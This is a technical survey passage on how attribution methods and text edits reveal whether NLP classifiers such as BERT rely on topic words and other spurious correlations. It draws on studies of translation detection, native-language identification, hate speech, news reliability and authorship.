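Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a BERT classifier that distinguishes translations from originals, and averaged each token's score over the test set. The 20 tokens with the highest averages for translations included "nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia", and the list for originals included "stuttgart". They concluded that at least part of BERT's accuracy came from topic.

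The same list contained plausible signs of translation, such as "sagte" (said) and "erklärte" (explained). Spoken German usually forms the past tense differently, and translators of speeches may have preferred these more formal forms. The semicolon, also in the top 20 for translations, could be a quirk of the data or a trace of Spanish punctuation.

A list of average scores cannot show how much of the accuracy depends on place names, because a word can have a high average but affect very few texts, as with "Gatwick" in the earlier example. The list for originals included the number "1732", which probably did not come up often in parliamentary debates.

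In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of names on the same data. They used software to find the names of places, people and organizations and replaced each one with a label for its type. In "John will go to Berlin", for example, a person label replaced "John" and a location label replaced "Berlin".

| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy |
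|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original wording | 0.92 |
| Original wording | Names masked | 0.90 |
| Names masked | Names masked | 0.89 |
| Names masked | Original wording | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech only | Parts of speech only | 0.78 |

The second row measures how much the original classifier relied on the masked names, which added only two or three points to its score. The third row shows that a new classifier could do almost as well without them.

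These figures probably understate the effect of names, because the software missed many of them. On 800 hand-labeled sentences from the same parliament, it found only 42% of the names, and 65% of what it marked was correct (F1 score 0.52). After masking, "alpen" (Alps) still had the second-highest average score for originals.

Topic words that are not names, such as "stahl" (steel) and "priester" (priest), also remained. The type labels may have helped the classifier too, since they preserved information about how often a paragraph mentioned a place.

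The last row of the table puts an upper limit on the effect of topic. Borah and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, which removes nearly all information about topic, and a classifier trained on the result was still right 78% of the time. Grammar alone was therefore enough for 28 of the 42 percentage points by which BERT beat guessing. The other 14 could come from topic or from vocabulary typical of translations. Grammar alone may be enough for more than 28 points, because this test used a smaller network with much less pretraining.

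### The topic floor

Masking works only for topic words that someone already suspects. For unsuspected topics, Borah and colleagues proposed a baseline called the topic floor, which is the accuracy a classifier would achieve using only automatically found topics. They ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, and assigned each paragraph to its most probable topic. They then counted how many paragraphs in each topic had that topic's more common label.

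Suppose that a topic model sorts 100 paragraphs, half of them translations, into three topics:

| Topic | Translations | Originals | Share with the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Steel | 8 | 22 | 0.73 |
| Budget | 12 | 18 | 0.60 |

Someone who knew only each paragraph's topic would do best by guessing "translation" for fishing and "original" for steel and the budget. These guesses would be right for $30+22+18=70$ of the 100 paragraphs, so the topic floor is 0.70. The floor is also the average of the last column, weighted by topic size.

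In general, let $O$ be the originals, $T$ the translations, $N$ the total number of paragraphs and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the topics. The floor is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|t_i|}{N}\cdot\frac{\max\big(|t_i\cap O|,\,|t_i\cap T|\big)}{|t_i|}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|t_i\cap O|,\,|t_i\cap T|\big)$$

The right-hand side is the definition of purity, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters matches known classes.

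For the parliamentary data, LDA, a common topic model, gave a floor between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the number of topics, which ranged from 2 to 500. BERTopic, a newer method that sets the number of topics automatically, found 207 and gave a floor of 0.62. Borah and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers with 0.62 instead of the 0.5 expected from guessing, and BERT's 0.92 is far above both.

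The floor describes the data, so it shows that topic was available as a clue but not that BERT used it. BERT could also learn to recognize the topics, since a version trained to predict which of the 207 topics a paragraph belonged to was right 57% of the time. Some of the topics may also carry genuine signs of translation, because topic models group texts by vocabulary, which includes verb forms.

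Borah and colleagues call 0.62 an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label, which seems too strong. Kumar and colleagues note that LDA topics are known to be poor features for classification, which suggests that LDA misses some information about topic. For example, LDA might assign a paragraph about Nicaragua's debt to a general budget topic, even though a classifier could still use the word "Nicaragua".

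The measure can also be too high. If every paragraph were its own topic, the floor would be 1. With 207 topics of about 200 paragraphs each, the floor would be about 0.53 by chance, even if topic and label were unrelated. Chance does not explain the result for translations, because LDA reached 0.61 to 0.62 with only 10 to 30 topics, where chance adds at most about 0.01.

### Countries and native languages

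Kumar and colleagues trained a native-language classifier that relied far more on place names. It lost almost 20 points on familiar forums when they masked just 20 typical words in the test posts.

The highlighted words gave an accurate impression of what this classifier relied on. Kumar and colleagues ranked words by average attention and, separately, by a gradient score. Almost all the words on both lists named countries, nationalities or languages, such as "sweden", "greek" and "polish".

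They then tried to train classifiers that did not use topic. The simplest approach was to mask the typical words in the training posts too. With 20 words masked, accuracy on familiar forums was 38.7%, about six points higher than the original classifier's on the same masked posts. The new classifier was evidently using other cues, but not all of them were stylistic. Even with 50 words masked, the words that received the most attention included "eu", "uk" and "us".

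Their main approach was adversarial training, in which a second network tries to recover the topic from the classifier's internal representation and the classifier learns to prevent this. After this training, the words with the most attention were only function words, such as "the", "in" and "of", and some punctuation, but the gradient list still included "greece", "romania", "finland" and "france".

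A masking test supported the gradient list. When Kumar and colleagues masked the 20 most typical words in the test posts, the new classifier's accuracy on familiar forums fell from 48.8% to 38.7%. The drop was about half the original classifier's, but still substantial. Someone who looked only at attention could have concluded the problem was gone.

Adversarial training to reduce the reliance on topic did not help on unrelated forums, where accuracy fell from 25.7% to 22.9%. People who mention Sweden on a forum about another subject are probably still more likely than others to be Swedish, so mentioning it remained a somewhat useful clue. The same training did help on English essays by applicants to American universities, raising accuracy on essay questions absent from the training data from 58.3% to 60.4%.

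### Arguments about guns and school uniforms

Argument mining is the task of finding sentences that give a reason for or against something. One widely used dataset contains 25,492 sentences on eight controversial subjects, including gun control, cloning and school uniforms. Researchers usually train on seven subjects and test on the eighth, so that a classifier can't succeed by learning the vocabulary of one debate.

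Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, found that testing on a topic held out of training was not enough to rule out reliance on spurious correlations. They trained BERT-based classifiers on the other topics, computed LIME scores for sentences on the held-out topic, and added up each word's scores. They then sorted the 20 highest-scoring words for each topic into topic words, argument words such as "if", stance words such as "safer", and others.

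The paper gives the share of topic words as 62.5%, but they fill only 53 of the 160 places in its printed word lists, or about a third. Topic words are still the largest group, with almost three times as many as argument words. The list for gun control contains no argument words, but it includes "criminals", "background" and "checks".

Adding up scores favors frequent words, as Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge. When they divided by frequency, rare stance words ranked highest and the argument words almost disappeared. Many topic words remained for every subject except cloning, the subject on which the classifiers did best.

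For a separate check, they trained a classifier that could not see most topic words. They hid all nouns, verbs and adjectives except for 67 that occurred in all eight debates, such as "people", "cause" and "support". They compared it with an ordinary classifier on the original dataset and on two others, one of sentences from Wikipedia and one of online debates about vaccination:

| Test data | Ordinary classifier (F1) | Most content words hidden (F1) |
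|---|---|---|
| Held-out subject, same dataset | 0.642 | 0.501 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.656 | 0.670 |
| Vaccination debates | 0.504 | 0.569 |

Hiding content words lowered performance by 14 points on the original dataset but improved it on the others. This is good evidence that the ordinary classifier had learned vocabulary that some of the eight debates shared but that did not identify arguments elsewhere. The improvement on Wikipedia sentences is small, though, and the 14-point drop overstates the role of topic because hiding content words also removed legitimate evidence, such as a description of the death penalty as "murder".

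Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also tested whether training on several related tasks together would reduce the reliance on topic, as earlier work had suggested. LIME gave content words about the same weight with or without this multi-task training. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) still describes as speculation the idea that BERT learns such shortcuts in argument mining, and tests whether these classifiers generalize from one benchmark to another.

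### Football and the names of groups in abusive language

The tweets about football show that a confound can be large enough to detect without an attribution method. Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most associated with abuse in the data, so their list could not show what the classifier had learned. The list was useful because it could be compared with one from a second Twitter dataset, whose creators had sampled almost at random. Nearly all the words on the second list were insults and obscenities, whereas most of those from the football data were not abusive.

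Even the 17 search terms used to collect the tweets helped predict the label. Removing them and retraining lowered F1 from 80.5 to 76.3, a somewhat smaller drop than for the 25 topic words.

A much larger problem appeared when the classifier trained on the football data was tested on five other collections of abusive language. Its F1 scores fell by 19 to 27 points, to between 53.0 and 61.7. Topic can't explain the whole drop, because the collections also differ in their sources and in what counts as abuse. But a change of source doesn't have to lower scores this much. Wiegand and colleagues used two datasets with less selective sampling, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia, and got scores of about 85 when they trained on one and tested on the other.

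The names of social groups are a harder case, because they are relevant to the task. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT to detect hate speech in posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They scored words with a perturbation method called sampling and occlusion. It masks a word or phrase $p$ and measures the change in the classifier's score $s$, but repeats this while a language model keeps rewriting the neighboring words:

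$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus p)\big]$$

The average is over the rewritten versions of the text $x$, so a word that matters only in combination with the words now around it gets less credit than it would under leave-one-out.

About half of the 20 words with the highest average scores were slurs. Others included "jews", "muslim", "mexican" and "mosques", which suggested that the classifier treated the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. The list also contained "niro" and "nitrous". BERT splits rare words into pieces, and these two start with the same letters as the top-ranked slur, so the classifier may have responded to a shared piece.

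To measure the reliance on group names, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained at least one of 25 such names and, they assumed, no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier labeled 22% of them hateful. They then tried two remedies. One was to delete the 25 names from all training and test texts. The other was to add a penalty to the training objective,

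$$\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

where the sum covers the group names in a text and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes their scores toward zero without hiding the names. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiment:

| Classifier | F1 on Gab, original | News articles correct (%), original | F1 on Gab, repeat | News articles correct (%), repeat |
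|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| 25 names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

Scores were lower in the repeat, but the pattern was the same. Deleting the names roughly halved the number of false positives. The highlights had therefore pointed to a large part of the problem but not all of it, because the classifier still labeled 10% to 16% of the articles hateful without the names.

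Deleting the names also made the classifier worse at finding real hate speech, which often consists of a claim about a group. The milder penalty avoided this problem but prevented fewer false positives. With a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues found that a stronger penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%. Purohit and colleagues found no such improvement.

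After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words. This drop is weak evidence by itself that the classifier had stopped relying on the word, because the training targeted the score used to rank the words. The drop in false positives on the news articles is better evidence because those articles were not used in training.

### News outlets and SHAP

Researchers have too few fact-checkers to label a million news articles one by one, so the NELA-GT-2019 dataset gives each article its publisher's reliability rating. A classifier can therefore succeed by recognizing the publisher. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, measured this by comparing a split in which articles from the same outlet could appear in both the training and test sets with one in which all test articles came from outlets absent from training.

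| Classifier | Familiar outlets (%) | New outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8 | 74.5 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3 | 75.4 |

Nearly all of the advantage of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, disappeared on new outlets.

Bašić and colleagues then asked whether SHAP would have exposed the problem. They could not check its scores for DistilBERT, which has no list of true weights, so they tested SHAP on the logistic regression. They ranked words and short phrases by coefficient size and by average absolute SHAP value. Only 18 items were in the top 50 of both rankings.

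The SHAP ranking left out nearly all the outlet names. "Breitbart", "cnn", "ap" and "natural news" were among the 50 largest coefficients but not in SHAP's top 50, and "tass", the Russian news agency, fell from 3rd by coefficient to 30th by SHAP. SHAP's list instead included words like "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

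A better explanation may be that the two rankings measure different things. As explained earlier, the usual SHAP value for a linear model is the coefficient times the word's distance from its average value. Suppose that an outlet's name has a coefficient of 3 and appears in 1% of articles, while a function word has a coefficient of 0.3 and appears in half of them. If each counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the average absolute SHAP values are

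$$3\times 2\times 0.01\times 0.99\approx 0.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5=0.15$$

The function word ranks higher because it makes a small difference to every article, whereas the name makes a large difference to a few. Both numbers are correct, but an auditor who read only the averaged list would miss the outlets because of the averaging, not the individual scores. In an article that contained the name, its SHAP value of 2.97 would stand out clearly.

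The same formula gives a word's score opposite signs depending on whether the word is more or less frequent in an article than on average. This may explain why Bašić and colleagues found that SHAP sometimes gave the same word as the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, which they consider impossible for logistic regression.

For DistilBERT, they read several dozen explanations and found many function words and punctuation marks among the highest scores. In one article, punctuation marks made up half of the top 20. They suggest that punctuation may be a sign of the classifier's uncertainty, because it seemed much more common among the top scores when the classifier was wrong. Another possibility is that the classifier had learned the outlets' house styles, which include punctuation.

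### Separating topic from style in authorship

Someone who wants to identify the author of an anonymous text faces a similar problem, since a journalist who always writes about politics is easy to recognize by subject alone. Testing on a new topic shows whether accuracy falls, but not why a particular text received the wrong author. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed an experiment that distinguishes errors of topic from errors of style:

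1. They took 508 articles from the *Guardian*, by 13 authors writing on four topics. In each run, they chose 12 authors and split them into two groups of six.
2. In training, one group's articles were all about one topic, such as politics, and the other group's were all about another, such as society.
3. In testing, they switched the topics.

A classifier that relies on topic will attribute a test article about society to an author whose training articles were about society, and that author is always in the wrong group. A classifier that fails to tell two styles apart should not particularly favor the wrong group. If it chose a wrong author at random, that author would come from the wrong group 6 times out of 11 (55%).

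The last column of this table can therefore be compared with 55%:

| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong author, same group (%) | Wrong author, other group (%) | Other group's share of all errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and style measures | 79.6 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 59 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 79 |
| Word sequences, parts of speech and style measures | 80.3 | 7.1 | 12.6 | 64 |
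| BERT, frozen | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 70 |
| BERT, one model per author | 51.6 | 8.2 | 40.2 | 83 |

The errors of the method based on grammar and style were close to what chance would produce, so topic had little influence on it. The predictions of the BERT models and the methods based on word sequences were much more likely to follow the topic. The poor result for frozen BERT is less informative, because Altakrori and colleagues trained only its final layer and used few articles.

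An ordinary test on new topics would not have revealed some of these differences. On such a test, a method using part-of-speech sequences and a BERT variant that had access to the unlabeled test articles were both about 71% accurate. When the topics were switched, the part-of-speech method chose an author from the wrong group for 16.6% of articles, and the BERT variant did so for 39.6%.

The experiment needs no highlights or list of suspect words, so it can detect reliance on topics that no word list could capture. It needs authors who have each written about several topics. Because topic perfectly predicts the group during training, the experiment measures how easily topic can mislead a method, not how much it does so on ordinary data.

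### How the highlights compared with the size of the confound

Dividing each classifier's loss of accuracy by its advantage over guessing makes the cases comparable. The native-language classifier, for example, was 42.5 points more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing among ten languages. Masking 20 words lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points, or 46% of that advantage.

| Classifier | Check | Accuracy before and after (%) | Advantage lost (%) |
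|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BERT | Names masked in test texts | 92 to 90 | 5 |
| Native language, ordinary | Typical words masked in test posts | 52.5 to 32.8 | 46 |
| Native language, adversarial training | Typical words masked in test posts | 48.8 to 38.7 | 26 |
| News reliability, logistic regression | New outlets | 83.8 to 74.5 | 27 |
| News reliability, DistilBERT | New outlets | 91.3 to 75.4 | 39 |

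Place names appeared among the top words for both translation and native language, but masking them had about nine times as large an effect for native language. Part of the gap arises because the software missed 58% of the names in the translation data. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of names masked, masking all of them would remove about 12% of the advantage instead of 5%. The loss could be larger, because names can substitute for one another, so masking some has little effect while others remain.

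The full word lists contained a hint of this difference. Only three of the 20 words on the list for translations were clear place names, whereas countries and nationalities filled almost the entire list for native language. Someone who picked out "nicaragua" and "bilbao" as evidence of a shortcut would have overestimated the shortcut's importance, but might have avoided this mistake by also noticing the verbs.

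The confound was easiest to miss in two cases. In one, attention did not reveal that the adversarially trained classifier still used country names. In the other, averaging the SHAP values lowered the rank of news outlet names, though the individual scores probably contained evidence of the confound.

All the classifiers in these studies were the size of BERT or RoBERTa, or smaller, so the percentages may not apply to current large language models. Most of the studies also used only one attribution method. Without a second method on the same classifier, they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

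## Tests that change the text to check a highlighted word

Anyone who can run a classifier can check a highlighted word, such as "flight", by changing the text and comparing the outputs. The simplest change is to delete the highlighted words, which is also a standard way to score attribution methods.

### Deletion scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) defines two scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for text $x$, $r$ the highlighted words alone, and $x\setminus r$ the text without them.

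$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

High comprehensiveness means deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence a lot. Low sufficiency means keeping only the highlighted words preserves most of that confidence. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

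The two scores can disagree about topic words. Take the earlier complaint text with ten words about air travel and "rude", and suppose that a method highlights only one word. One classifier needs any of the ten topic words, and the other needs all ten:

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness, any word enough | Sufficiency, any word enough | Comprehensiveness, all ten needed | Sufficiency, all ten needed |
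|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| rude | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For the first classifier, comprehensiveness favors a highlight on "rude", while sufficiency favors one on "flight". For the second, it is the other way around. An auditor who checks only one score could miss that a classifier relies on the topic.

Comprehensiveness also favors methods that themselves work by deletion. DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods and a random ranking on seven datasets, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. These are the five on which the classifier used BERT:

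| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Natural language inference | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

The test favors LIME because LIME finds words whose removal changes the output, and the test then removes those words. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the embeddings, so it can be correct about that effect and still score worse on this test. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of advantage when a test replaced words in the same way as the method it was scoring. LIME may also be more faithful in other respects, but this test cannot establish that. In Filippova and Ebert's planted-word experiments, where the correct answer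 did not depend on deletion, the gradient norm did better than LIME on BERT. Computing either deletion score also means running the classifier on fragments unlike its training texts, which Hase and colleagues object to.

### Rewriting a pattern out of the text

Deleting a word can break a sentence or change its correct label. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, tries to avoid this by rewriting the text. It also finds the patterns to test:

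1. A large language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The inference dataset yielded 625 candidates.
2. The system repairs or discards faulty code and merges duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test keeps a pattern only if it raises the odds of some label by at least half, both in one part of the data and in a part held back for confirmation. The ten patterns with the best overall scores go on to the next step.
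4. A quick screen looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should still choose the associated label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
6. The system runs the classifier on both versions and averages the shift in the probability of the associated label $y$:

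$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x)$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The table lists five of them:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift for BERT (points) | Exploited by |
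|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

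The fourth pattern is the clearest evidence that one model can use a correlation that another does not. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on the same 78 edited pairs, and the drop was significant for BERT ($p=0.0025$) but not for RoBERTa ($p=0.91$). An auditor therefore has to test the model actually in use.

The evidence for the last pattern is much weaker. BERT's average drop was about as large as for negation, but it came from only 27 distinct pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect. It is therefore still unclear whether BERT ignores the pattern.

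On a dataset of toxic online comments, both classifiers exploited all ten patterns, and the shifts were much larger. Removing terms for religious, racial or other groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. These figures are upper limits because the edits removed all of a comment's patterns at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still exploited nine.

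The largest shift, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", while the sentiment datasets showed no exploited patterns. This may be because a comment without its insults has little else that the classifier associates with its label, unlike a review that loses one word of praise. Ravuru and Srivastava expected the sentiment result because sentiment words express what the task measures, but that explanation is less likely because insults also express what a toxicity classifier should measure.

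### Matched sentences

Wang and Culotta avoid writing edits by searching the data for sentences that already differ in little more than one word. For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they take up to five words on either side and find the most similar context $s^*$ around a different word. With labels of 1 and −1, the word's effect is the average difference in label over its $N$ sentences:

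$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,:\,w\in s}\big(y_s-y_{s^*}\big)$$

In film reviews, the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence. The matching phrase has "rare" instead of "refreshing" and comes from a negative sentence, so the pair adds 2 to the sum. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matches one about the direction of "kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so that pair adds 0.

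Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta combine this average with measures of match quality. They train a small classifier on 200 to 300 hand-labeled words to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Its AUC (the chance that it correctly ranks a random spurious word against a random genuine one) was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets.

The method assumes that close matches exist and that nothing outside the matched context explains the difference in labels. Topic confounding can violate the second assumption. In the airline company's data, "I was on the flight to Boston" probably comes from a complaint, while "I was on the bus to Boston" probably doesn't. Such a pair would make "flight" look genuine, even though neither phrase contains a complaint.

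The formula also compares labels in the data, not the classifier's outputs. It helps decide whether a word should count for the task, but it cannot show that a model relies on the word.

In a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) tested classifiers on reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell by 10% to 37%. One likely reason is that they relied on words the edits left in place. In book reviews, for example, "free" was associated with negative opinions because reviewers often wrote that a free book was boring. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" reverses the opinion but leaves "free" unchanged.

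### Comparing highlights across datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for shortcuts by running one classifier on two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only for films. They proceed in three steps:

1. They rank words by the classifier's average attention, with a penalty for rare words.
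2. They repeat this on the second dataset and pick the words whose importance is much higher in the first.
3. They replace each suspect with synonyms and keep it only if accuracy changes enough.

Crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that did not, and which Wang and colleagues therefore count as true shortcuts:

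| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Kitchen products | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each step helped or did no harm, but crowdworkers still considered two-thirds of the words on the final list for film reviews genuine. They judged only what the words meant, not whether the classifier used them.

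Step 2 assumes that genuine words are important in both datasets and that shortcuts are unimportant in the second. It can mistake "delicious" for a shortcut because the word is a genuine sign of a good restaurant but rarely appears in film reviews. It can also miss a shortcut that both datasets share. Ravuru and Srivastava consider shared shortcuts common when researchers used the same annotation procedure for both datasets.

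Step 3 should remove words like "delicious", since replacing them with a synonym should leave the prediction unchanged. It did expose some odd behavior, as when replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction for one kitchen review from negative to positive. But the step is poorly suited to detecting reliance on topic. If a classifier has learned to associate air travel with complaints, replacing "flight" with "plane" keeps the same topic, so the prediction would stay the same and the method would wrongly remove "flight".

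Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, try to do without hand-labeled words or a second dataset. They compare a word's nearest neighbors in the model's internal representation before and after training. When "movie" appeared only in negative product reviews, its neighbors changed from words like "film" and "music" to words like "disappointing" and "fooled". Their score for the change in the neighbors' sentiment was 67.4 for "movie", compared with 0.09 after training on unbiased data. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03. The change did not extend to this close synonym, so it's unclear how well the method would detect a topic spread over many words.

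### Making a model forget a concept

Testing a whole topic is harder than testing a word. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *CausaLM* with a news article about Donald Trump. Deleting his name does not remove the topic, because another classifier could probably still identify him from the rest of the article. Rewriting the article to be about a different politician would also change the adjectives, the other people mentioned and much else. A simple correlation between the politician and the predicted sentiment might therefore suggest that a sentiment classifier has a political bias when it is only responding to the adjectives.

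Feder and colleagues change the model's representation of the text instead of the text. They train a copy of the language model further, on tasks that penalize it for retaining information about a concept, such as the topic, and reward it for retaining related concepts that should stay the same, such as the choice of adjectives. They estimate the concept's effect as the average difference between the classifier's predictions from the original representation and from the altered one.

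They applied this to four concepts (adjectives, topics, gender and race) in classifiers of sentiment and mood. Three of their four datasets included edited versions of the texts, so they could compare the estimates with the effect of actually editing the text.

The method requires a causal diagram to decide which concepts to preserve, and a wrong diagram can give a wrong estimate. Forgetting may also be incomplete, as Kumar and colleagues' native-language classifier still used country names after similar adversarial training. If some of the topic remains in the altered representation, the method tends to underestimate the topic's effect. Because forgetting happens before the classifier learns its task, the method compares the original classifier with a second one, which may learn to use other clues in place of the topic.

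### Explanations compared with human edits

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger dataset for checking such estimates. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect of each (the food, service, ambiance or noise). In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and its rating drops from four stars to two. The full set has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

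The measured effect of an edit is the difference in the classifier's output $f$, which is a list of probabilities for the five ratings. An explanation method predicts this difference without seeing the edited text. Its error is the average distance between the predicted effect $\hat{e}$ and the measured one over all $n$ pairs:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x')}\text{dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\;\hat{e}(x)\big)$$

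For instance, if an edit lowers the probability of four stars from 0.7 to 0.2 and a method predicted a drop of 0.3, the method's error for that rating is 0.2.

Abraham and colleagues tested CausaLM, concept activation, a version of SHAP for concepts, and three other methods. Most could not beat a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of worse food, the baseline finds another real review with bad food but the same service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. It needs a way to label the aspects of each review, but no access to the classifier's internals.

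An auditor could adapt the baseline to topics by comparing a message about a flight with an equally angry, long and detailed one about a hotel. But the restaurant results may not apply to topics, because an aspect such as the food often has its own phrase, which a person can change without changing the rest, while a topic affects most of the text.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses the same kind of data to explain a classifier. It trains a second model to copy the classifier's outputs on both the original texts and approximate edited versions. Unlike a linear student, the copy learns from examples in which one concept changes and the others stay roughly the same, which should make it less likely to confuse concepts that usually occur together.

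### Inserted and deleted sentiment words

Edits can also test attributions to a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) split GPT-2 Small's internal activity into 32,768 features with a network called a sparse autoencoder. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features and scored the features with SHAP and two gradient methods. To measure a feature's real effect, they changed its activity and recorded the shift in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

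For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The methods' scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Several methods can therefore highlight the same feature and all be wrong about it. Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the methods explained the small classifier while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output.

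To test SHAP against a known answer, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP could identify the features whose activity had changed. Its AUC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2 had still responded to the deletions, since its preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out. The experiment used one small model and one task, but its result is consistent with Loncour and colleagues' finding that attribution methods have trouble when the evidence is a missing word.

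An auditor testing a topic should try both deleting and adding words, because either edit alone can miss a word's effect. If any one of ten topic words is enough for the classifier, deleting "flight" from a message that contains all ten has no effect, but adding it to a rude message about a hotel raises the output from 0.4 to 1. If the classifier needs all ten, only the deletion has an effect.

### What else an edit changes

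An edit meant to remove one pattern can also change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's system accepted and found that 94 preserved the label. For the inference data, 45 of 50 edits preserved it, and the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely".

Even a few such errors matter when the measured shifts are only 7 to 15 points. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly changed its prediction each time, the average probability of "contradiction" could fall by up to 10 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Such errors cannot easily explain the fourth pattern in the table above, because they would have affected RoBERTa's predictions too. They could account for part of the drop on the patterns that both models appeared to use as shortcuts.

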